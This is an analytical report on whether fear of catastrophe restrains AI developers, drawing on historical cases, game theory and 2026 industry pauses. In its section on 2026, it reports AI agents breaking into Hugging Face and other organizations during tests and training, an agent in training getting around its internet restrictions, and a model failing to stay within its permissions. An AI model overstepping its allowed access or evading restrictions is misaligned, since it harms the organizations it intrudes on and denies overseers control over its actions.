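In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or tumor viruses might escape from a laboratory and spread. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and had as much to gain from it as anyone, signed the letter. By Berg's account, scientists everywhere complied, although nobody policed them. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the American government issued binding rules for the researchers it funded.

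Self-interest may have played a part in the pause, since the scientists and their staff would have been the first to fall ill, but so did concern for the public and the fear that politicians would impose stricter rules if the scientists did nothing. The biologists stopped before anyone had been hurt, because of a possible danger that later turned out to be smaller than they had feared. That makes the pause especially relevant to AI, where the worst harm is also hypothetical. However, the pause was short and covered only some experiments, and scientists could keep their careers and grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that such agreements need to come early, before companies dominate a field.

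### What made restraint possible?

Four conditions might explain why some of these people held back: they could see the danger, only a few had to agree, they could check on one another, and retreat was tolerable.

| Case | Danger visible? | Who had to hold back | Means of checking | Cost of retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage finance | Hidden by rising prices | Hundreds of firms | Poor | Lost growth, perhaps one's job |
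| Titan | Yes, but Rush dismissed the signs | One company | Available but refused | Perhaps the company |
| Japan, 1941 | Yes | A few leaders | Not the obstacle | Loss of China, risk of a coup |
| Missile crisis | Yes | Two governments | Aerial photographs | Moderate, and partly secret |
| Recombinant DNA | Only as a possibility | A small research community | Informal | Months of delay |

Visible danger was not enough to stop Japan's leaders, and the biologists stopped without it. Having few actors was not enough either, since Rush could have stopped on his own and did not. Verification mattered in the missile crisis. Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships for American planes to photograph. The biologists managed with less verification, perhaps because they knew one another and anyone who published forbidden work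 would be admitting to it.

Whether decision-makers had a tolerable way to back down best distinguishes the cases where danger restrained them from those where it did not. Kennedy could tell Americans that the missiles were gone, Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that Cuba was safe, and the biologists had other experiments to do. Japan's leaders, however, thought that retreat meant decline and perhaps assassination, and OceanGate was running out of money. Finance before 2008 is the exception, because managers could easily have declined to buy a second home but saw no danger in buying one. Restraint therefore seems to require both a danger that people take seriously and a way out they can accept, although five cases that differ in so many ways can only suggest this.

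### Famous disasters are not a sample

Disasters such as the Titan implosion can make personal danger look like a weaker restraint than it is, because most decisions to hold back go unrecorded. When an engineer cancels a dive, there is nothing to investigate. Suppose that 1,000 people each face a decision that could ruin them, 950 hold back, 50 go ahead, and 10 of those 50 are ruined. Someone who studied only the 10 disasters would conclude that danger restrains nobody, even though it restrained 95% of the people who faced it.

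The two studies of finance avoid part of this problem. Cheng and colleagues picked people from a conference list without knowing how their homes had fared, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz included banks that survived as well as banks that failed. But everyone in these studies worked in one industry before one crash, and scholars studied them because the crash was severe. A bank chief who had made the same bets in a decade without a crash would look bold and successful. The cases of restraint are no more representative, since historians write about the missile crisis partly because it came so close to war.

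The cases can therefore show that personal danger sometimes fails to restrain people, and how it fails, but not how often. Even a low rate of failure would matter when any one developer can go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five developers decided independently and each had a 95% chance of holding back, there would be a 23% chance that at least one went ahead. History can't provide the real rate for a danger that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the cases in which it did.

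## Have AI companies held back when danger became visible?

Several AI companies tried to give themselves an acceptable way to retreat, as Kennedy and Khrushchev each had, by promising in advance to stop if they could not make their systems safe enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of capability to a set of precautions, and committed the company to pause training whenever its models reached a level before the matching precautions were ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, barred it from developing a model further if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would define themselves.

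The companies soon added exceptions for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). By June it had pledged instead to slow down if every rival did the same, which the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls "a pledge that never has to be kept".

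In Roussel and colleagues' model, a developer level with its rival pauses alone only if a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad for it as a safe win would be good. A developer with a comfortable lead pauses alone if the ratio is at least about 1.4. This suggests that a developer whose ratio lies between the two would want roughly Anthropic's new rule, pausing when ahead and racing when level. The old rule suited only a developer with a ratio above 8.9, or one that never expected to have to follow it.

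### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, before any of the year's accidents became public. Amodei later wrote on X that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports.

In July OpenAI discovered that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had just rated at the highest level of its own scale for cyber danger. It limited access to the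 model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed accidents in which its systems had broken into three organizations during tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

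OpenAI's September pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in training got around its restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and within days said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government sites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once confident in additional safeguards. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

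KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, after its researchers raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) includes a headline from November 18, seven weeks after the halt, saying that OpenAI had listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenAI may have fixed the fault in the meantime, but it gave up only one release and kept its competitive position.

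Of the later delays, only Anthropic's was not prompted by an accident. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and he said the decision was not a response to any incident or credible suspicion of one. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

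Anthropic continued much of its other work. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale work was going on and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, but it put further general releases of frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. It also moved dozens of specialists to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, a sacrifice for a company that says its rivals are close behind.

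Outsiders can confirm little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. One piece of evidence against this is that Anthropic had already told investors, in its share prospectus of October 26, that it was delaying a new base model for more than a month. A company that lies in a prospectus can face legal action. Even Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic moved something.

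### What they asked one another to do

AI companies' leaders have proposed far more restraint for the whole industry than they have practiced on their own. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race".

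"Pacing" is a weaker demand than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back.

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of newer AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. The Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in 2023, and Musk signed its letter and launched xAI that same year. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. The six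 weeks he announced in November are about a ninth of the low end of that range.

Anthropic's CEO proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, with help from their governments, and that those governments then seek an agreement with China. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support. But Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release protects people against misuse, but much less against a system that escapes its developer's control during training. Musk's company xAI had also raised $20 billion to speed up its development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

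A joint limit needs a measure, and on November 22 Pachocki (2026) suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 2, the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity. On OpenAI's main test set, this was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Pachocki expects further large changes in what models can do when the logarithm reaches around 0.68 to 0.7.

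Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the weaknesses he acknowledges. Companies use different test sets, and a model that reasons at length before answering becomes more capable without its perplexity falling. Microsoft's head of AI objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The same article notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

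Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, since even a well-aligned system might slip beyond human control. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. In 2023, OpenAI had written in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds on AI, but that it did not yet know how to design a process for this.

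Amodei published his second essay on the same day as Altman and Brockman. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements, including a limit on how quickly AI can help build its successors, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In January he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. He now gives three reasons against one: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. A pause that included China would remove only the first reason. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want such a pause. If he wouldn't, he is less clearly a player in a trust game than he seemed in January. Amodei also promises to stop if safety turns out to be impossible, but Zvi finds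 no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time.

### Who objects

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he is right, each company will stop when it needs to. Relying on companies to do so might work for faults they can find in their own models before release. It would not work when a company sees a danger but expects a rival to run the same risk anyway, the situation Gao describes. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who dismisses the danger, has a simpler reason to object to a slowdown, since his company sells the chips others use to train AI.

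Donald Trump refused outright, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China during any slowdown. Trump and the Global Times both treat AI as a contest between countries in which slowing down means losing. Their opposition matters more than Zuckerberg's, because companies that would hold back only if others did too need governments to permit the agreement and preferably to enforce it.

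Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worried that incumbents would write the rules for frontier companies and shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the November essay. He also asked who would restrain the officials with the power to stop AI development.

### Why did they hold back?

Fear of catastrophe is one of at least five possible motives for what the companies did, and each predicts something different:

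| Motive | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Pauses in training as well as release, some without any incident or audience |
| Legal and political exposure | Pauses after incidents that outsiders know about, and few at other times |
| Staff pressure | Pauses after protests or resignations, mainly where many employees are worried |
| Share offerings | Announcements timed for investors, with products arriving on schedule |
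| Advantage over competitors | Leaders ask for rules that cost their rivals more than themselves |

OpenAI's pauses don't distinguish well between the first two. Each followed an incident in training or testing in which its agents had got out of control, so a company worried only about lawsuits would have paused the same activities as one worried about extinction. The timing helps a little, because the Senate inquiry that Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) began in September, after the August pause but before the larger one. OpenAI therefore didn't need an inquiry to make it pause, although it could easily have seen one coming.

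The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra has an even more ordinary explanation. Customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorized, so even a company with no fear of catastrophe might have shelved it. Staff also had some influence, since the company's own researchers raised the concerns. But "staff pressure" is a misleading term for this because it suggests a conflict between worried employees and reluctant leaders, when several leaders had signed the employees' statement themselves and Amodei took the title of his essay from it.

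Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of fear, because no incident forced it. Legal exposure would not predict it, at least not directly. However, one of the two reasons for the delay was to protect the model's weights, which are also the company's most valuable property. A thief could use them to compete with Anthropic as well as to endanger the world. The months of alignment work, and the transfer of staff to it, are harder to explain by commercial interest alone.

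The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic used the delay to promote its shares. The company began trading on November 19, after raising $81 billion according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Amodei published his essay eleven days later. The shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds had to buy them then because MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes. Even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, doesn't credit the essay with the rise. If Anthropic had wanted the delay to sell shares, it would have done better to publicize it before the offering. Instead, it listed the delay among the risk factors in its prospectus and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. That motive would explain, however, why Anthropic released new models ten days before the listing and delayed one that customers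 would not have seen for months.

The accusation that AI companies talk about safety to hurt competitors predates all of these pauses. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused Jack Clark of Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. The events of 2026 partly support both views. The two companies Alberto considers ahead, Anthropic and OpenAI, are now the ones asking for limits, as Sacks would predict. Anthropic has also barred its newest models from research on more capable successors for only 14 days, while Amodei wants Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone.

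But a frightened developer in a trust game would ask for the same thing, because it can accept a long wait only if its rivals wait too. Sacks's theory is worse at explaining why OpenAI published its perplexity figures. Pachocki acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and a company that wanted only to hamper its rivals would not normally help them plan.

Short pauses do not rule out real fear. In Bostrom's timing model, a selfish person who put the risk at 20% and had no rivals would wait about eight months before launching superintelligence, roughly six times as long as Anthropic's delay. But Bostrom also recommends moving quickly until the technology exists and pausing then, so someone who followed his advice would not yet have stopped for long. Rivals would also shorten the wait. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that Amodei may expect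 things to go well 80% of the time if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% of the time if somebody else does, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Those numbers are the commenter's guess, and the argument depends on whether Anthropic really is that much safer.

The most informative case would be a company that kept holding back while a rival overtook it. Liability, share prices and competitive advantage would give it reasons to resume, so only fear or principle could explain its restraint. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Giving up part of a lead is evidence of some concern, but it doesn't show what the company would do with no lead left. Anthropic's February policy suggests that it would continue development.

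### Did the warning shots slow the race?

Tan predicted that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. The accidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of that prediction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations. As Amodei admits, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so these accidents were milder than the disaster Tan had in mind.

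A prediction that no company will stop anything would be wrong, because OpenAI paused twice while its rivals carried on. Players in Tan's model can only deploy or hold back, so the model can't represent a pause of two or six weeks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, fits better because its firms can slow down for a while even if their rival never does.

The race as a whole did not visibly slow. Google disclosed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models that month. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to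 WPXI. At double speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

Progress might have been even faster without the warnings, so this doesn't establish that they had no effect. METR compares one year with the next, not the months before and after July. One reason for the acceleration is that AI now does more of the work, which would have sped up even a cautious industry.

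In Tan's formulas, a warning can matter if it makes a developer less sure that its own system is safe, though in the earlier example a player prefers to lead unless the chance of catastrophe is above 75%. If the accidents of 2026 had raised a developer's estimate from 20% to 50%, it would have kept racing, but with much more to gain from making its system safer first. A company with a few months' lead could then spend several weeks on safety and still expect to finish first. OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to this. Their behavior is compatible with Tan's view of how the race ends, because a company that has used up its lead would have no spare weeks left for safety.

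## How much irrationality should one assume in those who decide?

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, when they had a lead to spare. Anyone relying on developers' self-interest has to guess what they would do without one, and that guess depends partly on how rational the developers are. Political scientists in the 1980s argued over a similar question about nuclear deterrence, in which a country prevents an attack by threatening to retaliate.

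### The dispute over deterrence

Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janet Gross Stein argued in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985) that leaders often miss threats or explain them away. In 1982 Argentina's military rulers, who faced unrest at home, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. Lebow thought they needed a success so badly that they convinced themselves Britain would not fight. Britain retook the islands, and the head of the junta lost power within days. A stronger warning may do little to correct this kind of error, because leaders want to disbelieve the warning when they would lose a lot by backing down. If AI developers make the same error, those who would lose most by stopping will find it easiest to believe that their systems are safe.

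In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) defended the assumption of rationality. They admired case studies of deterrence as history but denied that these refuted the theory, because studies of crises leave out the many occasions when a threat worked so well that no crisis began. They also pointed out that the theory concerns what leaders choose, not how they think. A leader who never calculates anything may still back down when the likely consequences are bad enough.

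The political scientist James Fearon (2002) showed that crises can also mislead because threats tend to fail in the crises where they are most believable. Suppose that 100 states each consider attacking a country. If its resolve is doubtful, all 100 start a crisis, and a firm threat then turns back 50. If its resolve is obvious, 90 never try. The other 10 have already allowed for its resolve, so a threat turns back only 2. Someone who studied only the crises would find that threats work half the time when the country's resolve is doubtful and a fifth of the time when it is obvious, although the country suffers 50 attacks in the first case and 8 in the second.

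AI developers have selected themselves in a similar way. The people who run the leading companies in 2026 have heard many times that they might die in a catastrophe. Some people who were persuaded by this argument have resigned, and others presumably never joined. Repeating it to those who remain may therefore achieve little, even if it has kept many others out of the race.

Nuclear deterrence has a further difficulty, because carrying out a threat of mutual destruction would be irrational. Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, points out that the classical explanation of the long nuclear peace requires leaders to be rational when others threaten them and irrational when they threaten others. The appeal to self-interest avoids this contradiction, since an AI system that escaped control would harm its developer without anyone carrying out a threat. But it still depends on the developer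 noticing the danger and acting on it, and Jervis, Lebow and Stein doubted that leaders reliably do this.

Both sides of this dispute could be right. Leaders may respond sensibly to danger most of the time, as Achen and Snidal's argument requires, and still misread it occasionally. Their usual behavior matters a great deal in ordinary wars, but their occasional mistakes matter more when the danger could kill everyone.

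### Rational leaders can still fight

A destructive outcome doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states fight when both would do better to agree on the result in advance and avoid the losses of war. In his example, two states can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Any division that gives both sides more than $30 is better than war for both.

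One obstacle is private information. If each state is certain it would win, each values war at $80 and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. Fearon shows that when announcements involve no sacrifice or risk, a state gains by making whichever one leads its opponent to demand least, so the opponent learns nothing from it. Announcements become informative when a state must sacrifice or risk something to make them, as when it mobilizes troops or its leaders stake their political careers on a promise.

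AI developers also know things about their own progress that rivals don't. A developer that intends to race benefits if its competitors think it would join a pause, so rivals learned little when Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer a pause if everyone joined. Giving up several weeks of training is more informative if outsiders can confirm it.

The other obstacle is that states may be unable to keep their promises. A declining country may attack a rising one because the rising country cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later. A developer who is behind faces the same problem if the leader offers to share the benefits of superintelligence in return for a slowdown, since nobody could enforce the offer once the leader had superintelligence.

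Some people think superintelligence is a prize that only one side can have. Fearon allows that an indivisible prize could make rational states fight, but he finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006) goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. If he is right, a race for superintelligence would be hard to settle mainly because nobody could trust the winner to compensate the losers. That suggests looking for ways to make promises enforceable before concluding that the racers are irrational.

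### Different beliefs and different values

People often call a developer irrational when they mean that he estimates the danger differently or cares about different things. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus (2019) distinguishes leaders whom opponents see as abandoning rational calculation from those they see as calculating rationally but holding extreme preferences. Leaders in the second group may care very little about losses in war, value the disputed issue enormously, or be unusually willing to take risks. Someone with such preferences has a high break-even risk without making a mistake in reasoning.

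She also distinguishes leaders who seem extreme about one issue from those who seem extreme about everything. In her account, during the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, foreign governments at first saw Hitler as extreme about uniting Germans. They saw Saddam Hussein as extreme in general. The perception of Hitler was badly wrong, but the distinction is useful for AI because a developer may be careful with money, health and staff while placing an extraordinary value on being first to build superintelligence. His good sense elsewhere would then reveal little about how he would decide whether to build it.

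Whether different beliefs can be equally rational is a harder question. Fearon adopts a strict standard from the economist John Harsanyi, under which two rational people with the same information must reach the same probabilities. LeCun thinks doom is almost impossible and Kokotajlo thinks it is likely, although both know the field well and can read each other's arguments. By Harsanyi's standard, at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly, unless private information explains the gap.

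That standard is too demanding for judging individuals. It also assumes that people start with the same expectations before seeing any evidence, and there is no data on earlier superintelligences to settle what those expectations should be. When two people disagree, it doesn't identify which one is wrong. A fairer test is how someone handles evidence. A developer who revises a risk estimate after a test goes badly may be rational, even if the estimate still looks far too low. Finding a new excuse for every bad result is probably irrational, even when the developer's estimate happens to be right.

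### Does it pay to seem mad?

Some people may only be pretending to be reckless. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations", since nobody believes a sane person's threat to destroy himself. Ellsberg argued similarly in a 1959 lecture that a blackmailer could succeed if his victims saw at least a 1% chance that he might do anything. He later said he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice. Richard Nixon reportedly wanted North Vietnam to think he was capable of anything, and called this his "Madman Theory".

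The evidence since then is mostly unfavorable. McManus cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), she used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and compared them with what happened in military disputes. Her 2020 correction fixed an error in one variable that had affected all her main results, and covers 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders and 759 disputes. In the corrected results, other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness. When such leaders started disputes themselves, the other side was more likely to respond with force.

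A slight reputation for madness did help some militarily weak leaders during a crisis. Her results suggest that a stronger one backfires because opponents don't trust a madman to keep the peace after they give in, so they resist him. *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work* (Talmadge and Seitz, 2025) likewise predicts little future success from Trump's use of the tactic.

An AI developer might pretend to be unstoppable so that rivals give up. This never works in Roussel and colleagues' model of a race between two equal countries. A rival that fears catastrophe very little or very much makes the same choice whatever it expects the other country to do. Between those extremes, the two countries are in a trust game, and a convincing show of recklessness makes the rival race. A company might still scare away a small competitor's investors this way, but it would increase its own danger if it tried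 this against an equal that fears catastrophe.

### Telling the diagnoses apart

Since statements rarely settle which of the four diagnoses fits a developer who goes ahead, it helps to ask how each kind of person would behave in four situations:

| Diagnosis | New evidence of danger | A cheap way to insure himself | Outside checks | Limits that bind everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges the risk | Changes course if it convinces him | Sees no need | Expects to pass, but may think them a waste of time | Opposes them as unnecessary |
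| Accepts the risk | Changes course only if the risk now exceeds his break-even risk | Takes it | Resists those that could stop him | Opposes them, unless waiting is worth it to him |
| Trapped by competition | Carries on until rivals stop | Takes it | Accepts them if rivals must too | Supports them |
| Fails to act on his belief | Agrees, and carries on | Means to, but may put it off | May welcome being made to stop | Supports them, perhaps without much effort |

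The insurance test, which checks whether people protected themselves against a risk, worked well for bankers. They kept their shares and bought houses before the 2008 crash, and would have protected themselves more if they had knowingly accepted the danger. The test is weaker for AI because nobody can insure against extinction. The nearest equivalent is a precaution that takes almost no time or money, such as keeping a reliable way to shut a system down. A developer who neglects even that probably doesn't expect to need it.

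It is easier to tell why a developer takes the risk when each piece of new evidence bears on only one possible reason. A failed safety test should influence someone who had underrated the danger, while news that a rival has stopped should influence someone who felt trapped. Evidence that AI won't cure aging soon should influence someone who accepted the risk in the hope of a longer life. If none of these changes anything, the developer may not be acting on his beliefs, or he may have doubted the evidence.

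Refusing outside checks is suspicious but ambiguous. Rush refused to have Titan certified. He may have been too sure of his design to see the point of inspection, or he may have feared that the inspectors would stop him. A developer may have ordinary reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding delay. Refusing is more suspicious if the inspectors have agreed to keep those secrets and work quickly.

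Support for limits on everyone is probably the most informative of the four, because such limits remove competition as an excuse. The limits should burden the developer about as much as its rivals, since otherwise it may support them to gain an advantage. Zuckerberg's view that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary fits a low estimate of the danger better than a trap. Amodei's support for a law that slows every company fits a trap, but his view that a pause is undesirable partly because of AI's benefits is a form of acceptance.

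### A small doubt can help

Irrationality, or the suspicion of it, doesn't always make people more dangerous to one another. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players who face the same prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Suppose each player gets 1 in a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 1.

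Two players who are certain of each other's rationality never cooperate, however long the game. Each does better by defecting in the last round. Since both will defect in that round whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for many rounds.

Now suppose that one player thinks there is a small chance, δ (delta), that the other always plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. A rational player gains by imitating tit for tat, because a single unprovoked defection would reveal that he is only pretending, and from then on both would defect. Where a is the lone defector's payoff and b is the victim's, Kreps and colleagues prove that nobody defects while more than

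1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain, provided the players don't settle into a pattern that is needlessly bad for both. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and a 10% doubt, this comes to 73. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players therefore cooperate for at least the first 927. With a 1% doubt they cooperate for at least the first 297. These are cautious bounds, and real cooperation could last longer.

The doubt can sustain cooperation even when neither player holds it directly. If she knows that he is only imitating tit for tat, but he isn't sure that she knows, he keeps up the imitation and she plays along. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found that it predicted people's behavior well.

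In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the suspicion that a rival is irrational and will never stop can keep both firms racing until disaster. Restraint can last if each side instead suspects that the other will faithfully return it. AI developers who match one another's delays could therefore build a useful reputation even if some of them are only imitating good faith. But they need to see each other's moves and interact over many rounds. The last step before a decisive AI system would resemble the final round, when reputation no longer protects anyone.

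### How much recklessness can restraint survive?

A developer considering a pause doesn't need to be certain that its rival is sane. This report's own calculation uses the race between two equal countries to find how much doubt about the rival a developer can have and still have reason to pause. Let r be the chance that the rival races regardless, either because it underrates the danger or because it accepts the danger. The rival pauses with probability 1 − r. The winner's advantage, the level of luck and the 15% risk from racing are the same as before, and C is again the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

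When C = 2, the payoffs are:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.125 |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better by 0.05. If the rival races, pausing is worse by about 0.19. So pausing is the better choice when

(1 − r) × 0.05 > r × 0.19,

which holds when r is below about 21%. The same calculation for other values of C gives:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Highest chance of a reckless rival at which pausing is still best |
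|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 6 | 87% |

Restraint is therefore less fragile than one might expect. A country that counts a catastrophe as four times as bad as victory is good should pause even if it thinks the rival will probably race. Racing against a paused rival would harm it much more, through added danger, than pausing against a racing rival would.

These figures assume that a rival who isn't reckless will pause, but that rival must be similarly confident that the other country will pause too. If each country thinks the other expects it to race, both may race even though neither is reckless. The figures also describe a single decision. Roussel and colleagues note that a real race consists of many moves, so a country could pause first, watch its rival and resume if necessary. It would then lose less by pausing against a reckless rival, as long as it noticed in time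 that the rival was still racing.

### The least cautious developer

With more than two developers, their average recklessness is a poor guide to whether any of them will build a dangerous system. Suppose five developers could each build one, and each has a 10% chance of going ahead regardless of the risk. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

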